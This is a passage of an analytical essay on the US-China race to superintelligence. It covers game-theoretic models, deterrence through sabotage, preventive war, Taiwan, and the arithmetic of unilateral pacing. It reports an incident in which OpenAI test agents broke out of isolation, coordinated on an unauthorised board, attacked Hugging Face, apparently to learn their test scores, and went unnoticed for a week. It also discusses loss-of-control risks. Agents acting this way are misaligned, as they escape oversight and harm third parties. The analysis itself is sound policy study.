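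A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the others. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The values in the worked table amount to an enmity of 0.4, because losing is two points worse than winning and a disaster is five points worse than winning.

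When a team cuts its safety a little, it becomes slightly more likely to win and slightly more likely to cause a disaster if it does. It stops cutting when the two effects balance. If nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, every team chooses

*s* = μ / (*en*),

up to a maximum of 1. The report gives similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ set at 1, a completely reckless team with no ability would tie with a perfectly safe team of the highest ability, and the chance of disaster is:

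| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams makes the race safer in every case. More teams usually make it more dangerous, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. In that situation the weak teams take the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

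Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams don't know their own or each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take chances, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to hurry. When every team knows every team's capabilities, the leading team's safety level is its lead divided by its enmity. This supports the argument that an American lead would leave more room for caution, but it also implies that halving the enmity would improve safety as much as doubling the lead.

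Later work has qualified the information result. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that rivals who learn they are far apart in capability compete less, while those who learn they are close may start cutting corners. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) points out that a country that overestimates its rival may spend too much on capability and too little on safety. The missile gap was an error of that kind. Ignorance is safe in the original model partly because nobody in it makes systematic errors, as Joseph Alsop did.

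In the Oxford model, teams can't stay out of the race, and one of them always finishes. The model shows how competition makes teams less cautious once they have decided to build, but it can't show whether they would agree not to build.

### The case for a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that a moratorium on superintelligence could serve each country's own interests. In its model, two states each choose between racing, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if the racer wins, and pausing to maximise safety, with no risk. Racing makes a state more likely to win. A safe win is worth 1, and the value of a safe loss depends on how much the winner's advantage matters. The harm from a catastrophe can be many times the value of winning. The model also includes the size of the leader's advantage and uncertainty about whether anyone can build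 superintelligence at all.

The results fall into four "worlds". In "Preemption", both states race. In "Trust", each will pause if it expects the other to, as in a stag hunt. In "Safe Harmony", each pauses regardless of what it expects the other to do. In "Subversion", which is the new one, the leader is frightened enough to pause, but the follower sees a chance to overtake and races.

Their formulas give thresholds for when rivals race. Equally matched rivals who think the winner takes everything and are fairly sure superintelligence is possible will race if a catastrophe would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they need trust in order to pause, and above that each pauses whatever the other does. When the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning if both pause, subversion occurs if a catastrophe would be between about 1.4 and 3.6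 times as bad as a win would be good. Above that range the follower pauses as well, because the course that gives it the best chance of overtaking also carries a substantial risk of catastrophe.

Most people would say that losing control of the world to machines is more than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. But the thresholds assume that the worst possible loss has a payoff of zero. A government that thought a Chinese victory was as bad as a catastrophe would race against an equally matched rival that was pausing, no matter how bad it thought both outcomes were. This is the same weakness pacing had earlier, because in this model a state that pauses can still lose to another state that pauses.

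The 15 per cent is an assumption too. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys, including one of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a one-in-ten chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The surveys didn't measure how much racing adds to the risk, and nothing in them implies that pausing would bring it to zero. The conclusion depends less on this figure than one might expect. With a 5 per cent risk, the thresholds for equal rivals become 2.9 and 5.2, so there is still a range in which trust would be enough. In the model, a safer race is also slower, which makes it less tempting.

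Roussel and colleagues concede that there seems to be little room for a moratorium now, but they think that room is growing because people are becoming more afraid of AI. They cite open letters, government summits and polls, including one in which 64 per cent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe. This evidence is weaker than the model, since it is largely about Western researchers and the American public, and a moratorium depends on what a few people in Washington and Beijing believe. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition and commissioned some of the polling.

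### The Manhattan Trap

People who want a race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues from these assumptions, without estimating the risk, that a race is too dangerous to enter.

A state would have to get past three dangers to win. Its rival might attack first. If it avoided war, it might lose control of a system strong enough to defeat any army, including its own. If it kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners, so an American victory could destroy the liberal democracy it was meant to protect.

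Katzke and Futerman conclude that each country should prefer mutual restraint and would race only if it expected the other to. This is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. On those numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. That low threshold helps explain why they believe checks on an agreement wouldn't have to be perfect.

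The argument works well against anyone who wants to race to superintelligence because it would be all-powerful, and who also thinks it would be easy to control. It is less convincing as a general proof. Katzke and Futerman say that a "non-negligible" chance of war, lost control or political collapse would make both countries prefer not to build. But in the top row of the worked table, racing is still the better choice even though the chance of disaster is 5 per cent, which is not negligible. Their conclusion depends heavily on the value of 10 for mutual restraint, which they chose rather than derived.

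They also give an example in which racing makes sense. The United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control. It also believes that if it doesn't build superintelligence, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about survival will build. But the example treats the 20 per cent as fixed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing makes an opponent more likely to race, so that figure might fall if the United States held back.

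### When the race lasts for years

Real governments can change their minds. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two companies that can speed up or slow down at any time, and suggest that the results may also apply to the United States and China. In the model, safety research advances at a steady rate. There is no danger while AI capabilities stay behind safety research, but once the leading company's capabilities move ahead of it, the risk of disaster rises with the distance between them.

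Of the two basic strategies, only racing is stable when the risk is low, and only pacing is stable when it is high. In between, either can last. This is close to the pattern in the worked table, which is reassuring because this model is much more realistic. Pacing is awkward for a country that is ahead, because at some point it stops and waits while the follower keeps racing until it draws level. Pacing is also harder to sustain if companies can hide new capabilities for a while, because a country that cheats can build up a larger lead before its rival responds.

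The expected length of the race also matters. When Abraham and colleagues let countries choose again in every round, cooperation was easier if AGI was unlikely to arrive in the next round, because a country that broke the agreement would have longer to suffer from its rival's response. Governments that believed superintelligence was a year away would have less reason to worry about that response.

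*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can't restart once they stop. Each fears that the other may be a "crazy type" that never stops. If this fear is strong enough, both race until disaster strikes, even if both are sane and would rather stop. Better monitoring doesn't always help, because a company that would quickly learn that its rival had stopped may prefer to wait for the rival to stop first.

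### Who decides, and what do they believe?

All these models treat a country or a company as one rational person. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that an American president also has a shorter horizon, with an election every four years. A president can announce the benefits of winning before the next election, while a disaster may come after he has left office. Companies consider even less. In *Racing to Ruin*, a company takes into account its own lost profits but not other people's lives, and it continues as long as further work would raise its future profits faster than it adds to the risk of losing them. If another year of work would raise profits by 20 per cent and carry a 10 per cent chance of disaster, the company would continue.

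Leaders may also have personal reasons to take the risk. Katzke and Futerman count the concentration of power as a danger to the country, but whoever expected to hold that power might want it. A commenter on the LessWrong post observes that superintelligence might also let a leader avoid aging.

Disbelief is a bigger problem, because one sceptical government can be enough to start a race. Suppose Washington believes the risk estimates in the middle row of the table and Beijing believes those in the top row. Beijing will race whatever Washington does. Washington knows this and races too, although by its own estimate it can expect −1.2 instead of 0.5. Only an American government that believed the bottom row would still hold back. The same could happen with the countries reversed, or if each merely suspected the other of disbelief. Chinese officials have published warnings about loss of control,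 but some leading Chinese engineers think the danger is remote, and an American reader can't tell which view would prevail in a crisis.

The more participants a race has, the more likely it is that at least one doesn't believe in the risks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. If any one project could cause a disaster, the least cautious one can decide the outcome for everyone. For now, the shortage of advanced chips keeps the number of serious contenders much smaller.

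### How likely is a disaster?

Published guesses of the risk fall on both sides of the 10 per cent threshold in the worked table. According to the LessWrong post, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have put it at 10 per cent or more. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said it is "not zero", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thinks it is probably not negligible. Roussel and colleagues report that typical survey answers for human extinction are around 5 per cent. These are opinions about AI in general. Nobody has measured how much more dangerous two racers are than one, which is the difference between the middle and bottom rows of the table.

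An accident in July 2026 provides some evidence about control. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

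In August 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to find out how the test would score them.

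This is good evidence that a leading company can fail to contain its agents and take a week to realise it, and it shows that agents can cooperate on a large scale without permission. A theory of AI safety that relies on developers noticing trouble at once now looks much less plausible.

We can't infer the chance of a catastrophe from the Hugging Face incident. The agents were taking a hacking test, so they had been set up to hack, though not to hack Hugging Face. OpenAI was able to act against them once it knew, whereas in a catastrophe people would try to stop the system and fail. We also don't know how many comparable tests passed without incident, so we can't calculate how often this kind of failure happens. Even if we could, the rate might not hold, because OpenAI has since changed its safeguards and future models will be more capable. Nor can we tell from one accident at one company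 whether competition with China contributed to it.

How far the break-in should change someone's estimate of the chance of disaster depends on what they believed before. Suppose control is either hard, with a 30 per cent chance of disaster, or manageable, with a 1 per cent chance, and that an incident like this is three times as likely if control is hard. Someone who had given "hard" a one-in-ten chance should raise their estimate of disaster from about 4 per cent to 8. Someone who had given it a one-in-five chance should go from about 7 per cent to 13. With the payoffs in the worked table, the first person should still want to race, but the second should now be willing to hold if China would.

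## Could the pursuit of a lead provoke an attack?

It could, but the attack is much more likely to be sabotage than war. A government that expects a rival to overpower it permanently has a reason to act while it still can. But if the rival has nuclear weapons, the government would need to be very confident of this before starting a war, and forecasts about superintelligence are still very uncertain. Covert cyberattacks are much less risky, so a government might try them on much weaker evidence.

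### Why strike early?

A preventive war is a war fought to stop a rival from growing stronger. Scholars of international relations usually explain such wars as a commitment problem. Two governments in a dispute can normally find a bargain that both prefer to fighting. But if one will soon be much stronger, it can break the bargain later, and the other will have no way to enforce it. The government that will be weaker may therefore prefer to fight now, even if neither is mistaken about the other's strength.

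Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply this to AI by asking what would happen if other countries feared that the United States would use powerful AI to threaten their survival, which they call "trampling". An American promise not to do so would be hard to believe, because the gains from breaking it might far exceed any penalty, and the officials who made it might leave office or change their minds once they had the power. A private American project could cause the same alarm. After AlphaGo's victories at Go, Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google's DeepMind as part of American state power.

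Before attacking, a government would have to believe that the lead was coming, that it would last, that the leader would use it to dominate others, and that an attack would stop it. Suppose it gives each of these an even chance, assuming that the ones before it are true. The chance of all four is then one in sixteen, so an attack makes sense only if domination would be more than sixteen times as bad as the consequences of attacking. Few outcomes would be that much worse than a nuclear war. But if a breakthrough raised each of the four chances to 90 per cent, domination would have to be only about one and a half times as bad. These numbers are illustrative, but they show how a breakthrough could quickly make a cautious government willing to attack.

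Sabotage is the likelier response. If a country attacks with malicious code that nobody can trace, being dominated by its rival could easily be sixteen times as bad for it as the consequences of the attack.

The attacker might also be the country in the lead. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, conclude that war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to attack to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. This makes sense, because a country that has AGI knows what the technology can do, while a country trying to prevent a monopoly has to act on a forecast. If they are right, Americans who worry about a Chinese attack should also worry about what their own government would do to a Chinese company about to catch up.

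### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that governments could use the threat of sabotage to keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, and Eric Schmidt used to run Google. Alexandr Wang is the executive who told President Trump that America must win the AI war. They call their idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return.

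Under MAIM, a state that tries to get sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to disable the project. They would start with espionage and go on to covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run. If that failed, they could launch open cyberattacks and finally bomb the data centres. Each step would show that they were willing to take the next one.

Rivals would have reason to act because the leading state could dominate them if it kept control of its superintelligence, and the AI could threaten everyone if it didn't. Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore expect that no state would dare to bid outright for a monopoly. Their strategy still calls for the United States to stay competitive in AI, and it also includes keeping dangerous capabilities away from terrorists.

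Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied to critics of MAIM in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, arguing that sabotage is practical today. The biggest data centres are too large and give off too much heat to hide underground easily. Security at most AI companies is poor, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, because both aim to stop a project before it is finished.

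The comparison with Iran is less reassuring than its proponents suggest. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and neither did Iraq when Israel bombed its reactor in 1981. The United States and China both have them. The lower steps of the escalation ladder are believable between two nuclear powers, but a threat to bomb data centres in Virginia or Inner Mongolia is much less so.

### Would the threat work?

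Deterrence is easier when everyone knows what will provoke an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research and development that runs without people. They also say a red line needn't be exact. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without defining "sufficiently", and no rival seems eager to test the threshold.

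But everybody notices a nationwide power cut, whereas AI companies are automating their research gradually and in private. A company could avoid crossing the line by keeping a few people nominally in charge. Some companies intend to cross it. Tang Jie of Z.ai has told his staff that he wants a system that can rewrite its own code, so a strict reading of MAIM would make his company an American target.

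Governments would also have to know how far their rivals had got. David Abecassis, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anybody could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months or years. They add that poor information makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their plan includes inspections to improve that information. This is true, but poor information is more dangerous when a government has promised to attack on the basis of it.

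The break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI took about a week to trace to its own agents, shows how easily such a government could misjudge who was behind an attack. If a Chinese data centre suffered a similar attack during a crisis, officials in Beijing might well assume that Washington had ordered it. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't depend on knowing who carried out an attack, because the risk of sabotage is itself a deterrent. They may be right about deterrence, but a government that blames the wrong country can still start a war.

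Bombing would also achieve less than one might expect. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for RAND, points out that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. If each doubling of compute is worth about three and a quarter months, as a rule of thumb suggests, destroying half of America's AI computing power would cut its lead over China by about three months. To remove a 16 to 1 advantage, China would have to destroy fifteen-sixteenths of it. The rule is loose, and a strike might also kill researchers or wreck a crucial training run, but three months would be little to gain from a war with the United States.

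Critics at RAND also argue that a state under threat might as well continue its project, since it loses the project whether it gives it up or its rivals destroy it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is still useful, because a state that insists on racing has to spend money protecting itself, which slows it down, and reveals what it wants by refusing to negotiate. This is a reasonable defence of MAIM as a way to slow a race, but it gives up some of the original claim that no state would dare to try. *Against racing to AGI*, which is sympathetic to deterrence, also expects it to slow AI progress rather than stop it for good.

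The two sides disagree most sharply about whether data centres should be easy to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja don't want states to protect them so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation. Mazarr wants the United States to hide, disperse and defend them. He says MAIM gets the Cold War backwards, because each side's ability to retaliate after being hit kept the peace by making a first strike pointless. He proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that both become resilient enough to survive an attack anyway. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience, whichever course AI takes.

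Mazarr's plan is better if AI improves gradually. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no single moment would be worth a war. The fairly steady American lead since 2023 fits that view. If AI improved suddenly, well-defended data centres would protect whichever country was about to dominate the other. MAIM might then be the only plan with any chance of stopping that country, but the danger of war would be serious. *Against racing to AGI* warns that once projects can resist hackers and saboteurs, only the threat of missiles is left.

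### Taiwan and the atomic monopoly

An attack might also come by way of Taiwan. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, compares the present with the American atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949. He wrote in June that Anthropic's hacking model, Mythos, had given America at least six months with a weapon that China lacked. He thinks Xi Jinping has little reason to trust American self-restraint, and that the risk of an American cyberattack grows the longer Xi waits. China might therefore consider "getting its retaliation in first".

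The most likely target, according to Ferguson, is TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all of the world's most advanced chips. Without invading, China could claim the right to collect customs duties on goods entering Taiwan and challenge the United States to respond. Ferguson thinks this would be a good moment for China to try, because the war with Iran had used up much of America's stock of some munitions. Iran had also closed the Strait of Hormuz with little more than threats, mines and a few drones. He believes a crisis over Taiwan's chips is much closer than most experts assume.

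The Soviet Union did not attack the United States during the atomic monopoly, which is the obvious problem with the comparison. Ferguson credits President Truman's government with striking self-restraint, but that explains only why the Americans didn't attack. The Soviets must have had other reasons. They had no practical way to destroy the American factories that made the bombs. They also had their own bomb project, helped by spies inside the American one, so they could expect the monopoly to end. An early attack makes sense only if the rival's lead will last and the attacker can stop it, and neither was true for Stalin. The period therefore neither refutes the theory of preventive war nor supports it.

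Xi has better means than Stalin had, because American AI depends on factories about a hundred miles from the Chinese coast. But he has little reason to think the American lead in hacking will last. Ferguson himself cites Anthropic's estimate that others would match Mythos in six to eighteen months. If China expects to have the same weapon within a year or so, it would be foolish to start a war over it.

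Taking TSMC also wouldn't protect China from an American cyberattack. Mythos runs on chips that are already in data centres, and a Chinese move on Taiwan might persuade Washington to use it. Over a longer period, China would gain a great deal if it captured the factories in working order. But they need foreign equipment, and the Dutch company ASML, which makes the most important machines, could stop servicing them. Ferguson thinks that threats to do this, or to destroy the factories, are hollow because America relies on the chips. That is a good reason for America not to wreck the factories now, but it would no longer apply once China controlled them and kept the chips for itself.

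If Taiwan's chip factories closed, both countries would suffer. American companies would keep their existing computing power, about 16 times China's, so their advantage would shrink only slowly. Chinese companies would lose many of the American-designed chips they now buy or rent. Taiwan was a likely cause of war long before anybody worried about AI, and a race for chips makes control of the island more valuable. This is a good reason to expect any crisis over Taiwan to be more dangerous, but it is weak evidence that Xi is about to start one.

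Ferguson wants the two governments to use their joint dominance of AI to stop models as dangerous as Mythos from spreading, much as nuclear powers tried to stop the spread of the bomb. He notes that the Soviets weren't ready to discuss limits on their weapons until they had caught up with the Americans. He thinks China should want an agreement now, because it is behind and therefore vulnerable. But China might reason as the Soviets did and refuse any limits that would keep it behind.

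### The second of three risks

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, an October 2026 paper by Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung, gives a broader account of how a race could lead to war. The three risks in its title are that the United States could lose the race, that the race could provoke a conflict, perhaps a nuclear one, and that people could lose control of AI altogether.

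The paper describes several ways a race could lead to conflict. A race would speed up the use of AI in warfare and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. A weaker nuclear power might let a machine decide when to launch its missiles, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a partial precedent. AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, so each side could overestimate its own strength. One government might enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had hacked its weapons, and both might expect to win. A government that feared losing its nuclear deterrent to AI could also be quick to fire, even if the fear were mistaken.

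The paper acknowledges weaknesses in the argument. Politicians are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see it. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine a country starting a war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But the paper also notes that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

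In 1962, however, President Kennedy had photographs of the missiles, whereas nobody can photograph an AI model becoming superintelligent. The paper says that war would be especially likely if an intelligence explosion were evident, but it doesn't estimate how likely any of this is. Its case for deliberate preventive war is therefore weak, and rests mostly on older wars and other people's reasoning.

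The argument that a race could lead to war by miscalculation is stronger, because it doesn't require anyone to believe in superintelligence. Two governments only have to put AI into their armed forces before they understand it, and then misjudge each other. This could happen without a race to superintelligence, but a race would give them less time to understand the AI they deploy.

The paper also makes a good objection to Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that a long American lead would allow time for safety. He seems to assume that China would let the United States reach superintelligence first and then either accept American terms or be defeated with tolerable losses. If China tried to sabotage American projects instead, the United States might use up much of its lead defending them.

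### Can a clear lead keep the peace?

Many supporters of an American lead would say that weakness invites attack. Wars often start when both sides think they can win, so a lead that nobody could doubt might prevent one. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers on how competition over AGI could affect stability, asks whether the greatest danger lies in the race itself or in the uncertain period before AGI arrives. If it lies in the uncertain period, getting through that period quickly has obvious appeal, and one contributor, Sarah Kreps, argues that faster development could make the world more stable.

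But uncertainty can also make leaders cautious. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a summary reposted by an Argentine defence university, says that doubt about AGI might make the pressure for preventive action especially powerful, or might discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger they can't measure. An American breakthrough could remove that doubt and convince Beijing that it would lose a war, but also that it had only a few months left in which to fight one.

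A lead can deter an attack at one time and provoke one at another. Attacking is less attractive when a country already has a lead it could use to defeat the attack, but a lead that is growing fast gives the other side a reason to attack before it gets any bigger. The American atomic monopoly was mostly the first kind of lead, since the Soviets could do little about it. A rush to superintelligence would create the second kind, at least until the leader was strong enough to defend itself.

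An American lead is therefore less provocative if China thinks it can catch up. Anthropic says it wants to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months, and the White House promises "global AI dominance". Both statements give Chinese officials a reason to doubt that China can catch up, but neither seems to have caused panic so far. According to Mazarr, most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual competition rather than an approaching moment of defeat.

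## Can one side slow down alone?

The United States could slow down alone for a while and stay ahead. It leads China by roughly half a year, so it could delay its own progress by about that long even if Chinese companies kept going at full speed. It could delay longer if they slowed too, which they probably would somewhat, because they would have fewer new American models to copy.

### Amodei's plan

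The best-known proposal is *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic. He says he changed his mind about speed because AI is accelerating its own development by helping to build its successors, and because of the break-in at Hugging Face. He worries that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

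Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Today's models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers have plenty to study. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if companies used the time well. He calls this pacing, and says it does not mean halting training.

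His plan has three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so they could check whether it was keeping its safety promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law gets in the way. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, including China's.

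Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the evaluators have not received the full access that AI companies promised, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed turning the plan into American law, with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

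In a passage Qian quotes, Amodei sets a limit on the second step, saying that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead China's, because otherwise Chinese projects will pull ahead. He therefore wants to keep the lead as large as possible. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he backs restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against the theft of models, and measures against unauthorised distillation.

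### How long would the lead last?

We can measure progress in months at the normal American pace. Let *L* now stand for the American lead, *a* for American speed and *c* for Chinese speed, with both speeds as fractions of that pace. China gains *c* − *a* months of ground every month, so it draws level after

*T* = *L* / (*c* − *a*).

By then America has delayed its own progress by (1 − *a*) × *T*. With the lead of 6.5 months given in 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, the results are:

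| American speed | Chinese speed | China draws level after | Delay gained by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | Full | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | Full | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| Three-quarters | Full | 26 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | Three-quarters | 26 months | 13 months |
| Half | Half | Never | Half a month for every month |

In the first three rows, the delay equals the lead no matter how much America slows down. This is Amodei's limit, and it is correct if China ignores what America does. If Chinese companies slow to three-quarters speed, the same lead allows twice the delay.

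They have some reason to slow. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* compares China to a water-skier, who can sometimes go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* instead uses the term "drafting", after cyclists who shelter behind the leader. Chinese companies can distill and imitate American AI, and can buy the same training exercises more cheaply a few months later. ChinaTalk estimates that this help roughly halves China's lag, and concludes that America would lose part of its lead by slowing down, but probably not all.

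Some Chinese executives also doubt that copying can put them ahead. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, the founder of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, banned his AI researchers from distilling other companies' models. A Chinese news outlet paraphrased him as saying that distillation could keep closing the gap but would hardly ever let them surpass Claude.

A follower that copies doesn't keep a steady speed, though. When America slowed, Chinese companies would still have several months of American work to catch up on, and they would slow only as they ran out of work to copy. Suppose Chinese companies could gain six index points a year unaided and America dropped from 14 points a year to seven. In the simple model of a fast follower, the American lead would shrink from eight points towards one but never vanish. If Chinese companies could gain 12 points a year unaided, they would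 draw level in about 16 months. Nobody has measured their unaided speed, so "three-quarters" is only a guess.

Amodei's target of an extra year or two depends on this guess. At half speed, America would gain a year if Chinese companies slowed to about 77 per cent of full speed, and two years if they slowed to about 64 per cent. If they didn't slow at all, the present lead would give America only about six months.

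### What could upset the arithmetic

The size of America's lead is uncertain. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports an analysis by a Norwegian defence researcher, who found Chinese models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. If America slowed to half speed while China kept its pace, a four-month lead would disappear in eight months and a ten-month lead in twenty. ChinaTalk adds two months to the usual estimate to account for models that American companies have built but not released.

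All the leading American companies would have to slow down together. If one carried on, the American frontier would keep moving at that company's speed, and Chinese companies could copy from it. Amodei admits that some agreements between companies would face legal obstacles without the government's support. President Trump opposes slowing down, as Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down*.

China might also speed up. If American law restricted the use of AI to automate AI research and Chinese law did not, Chinese companies could move faster than American companies did before the restriction. At one and a half times that earlier pace, they would catch up in 6.5 months if American companies had slowed to half of it. A spy who stole the best American model could erase the lead in a day.

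America also wouldn't have to commit to half speed for 13 months. If Chinese companies came too close, American ones could speed up again. American companies would also keep far more computing power, so they could run many more copies of an equally good model. But the American government would need to know how close China was, and speeding up could take months, so a cautious government would keep some of its lead in reserve. If it insisted on staying three months ahead, it could give up only 3.5 months of its lead, which would allow seven months at half speed.

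How much ground America would lose also depends on how it slows down. ChinaTalk considers limits on computing power, which would set American companies back less than one might expect because each further advance takes a multiple of the compute used for the last. As a rule of thumb, doubling compute is worth about three and a quarter months of progress, so companies that gave up half their compute would fall back by only that much. The other option is to wait longer before releasing finished models. If American companies waited an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change.

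But delaying releases wouldn't slow the work inside the companies. The Hugging Face attack came from an unreleased OpenAI model, so a rule about release dates would not have prevented it. Such a rule would help most against criminals who use public models.

Stopping distillation, as Amodei wants, fits with pacing in the short run because it slows China down. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data copiers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though they may cost it 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue, according to Hindustan Times. The newspaper warns that American companies may regret their success. A Chinese company that can't copy has to learn to do original research, and if it learned to do so well, it would have less reason to slow down when America did.

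### How large a lead is enough?

On a trip to Washington, Qian heard several people say that America should first get further ahead and could then be more comfortable with pacing. When she asked, "How far ahead is far ahead?", nobody seemed to have a clear answer. She infers from the range of American policies that the real answer is "the larger, the better", which means that no lead will be large enough.

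Qian thinks the problem is psychological. For at least a year, tests have shown China months behind, yet people keep saying that it is catching up. When the tests are reassuring, they cite China's engineers, power stations or robots instead. If the fear doesn't depend on the size of the gap, widening the gap won't end it, and people can always use "get ahead first" as an argument against regulation.

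She is right that people who make this argument should name a number. But a larger lead does give America more time, and the lead it needs can be calculated. To slow down by a year or two while China continues at full speed, and still be three months ahead at the end, America would need a lead of 15 to 27 months. This is close to the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants by 2028. A government that set such a target, and promised to slow down once it got there, would have answered her question. People could still disagree about whether America had reached the target, since published estimates of the lead already range from two to ten months.

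How America gets further ahead matters more than Qian's question suggests. Suppose a dangerous level of capability is 24 months away for America at the normal pace, and China, 6.5 months behind, keeps going at full speed and gets there in 30.5 months. If America first doubles its speed for 6.5 months, its lead grows to 13 months, but China still arrives in 30.5 months, so America has no more time than before. If chip controls instead slow China to three-quarters speed, China arrives after nearly 41 months, and America can take ten months longer.

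One good reason to sprint first follows from Amodei's remark about 2023. Researchers may learn more about safety from a month with a strong model than from a month with a weak one, so a company might want to reach strong models early and then wait. But it would be handling dangerous models sooner, and Chinese companies would have better models to copy, so they would probably reach strong models early too. The company would also have to stop as planned, while its rivals were catching up and its most profitable product was almost ready.

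People give reasons besides China for continuing to develop AI. In the November essay, Amodei also cites the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely. thezvi wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. Anyone who cites China as a reason not to pause could usefully answer the same question, because if they would oppose a pause even then, no American lead would change their mind.

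### What safety rules cost

Most proposed regulation would slow companies down much less than pacing. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander tries to estimate what such regulation would cost. He starts from the main American bills of 2025, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. They would make the largest companies publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether models could help cause mass casualties, and report bad results to the government.

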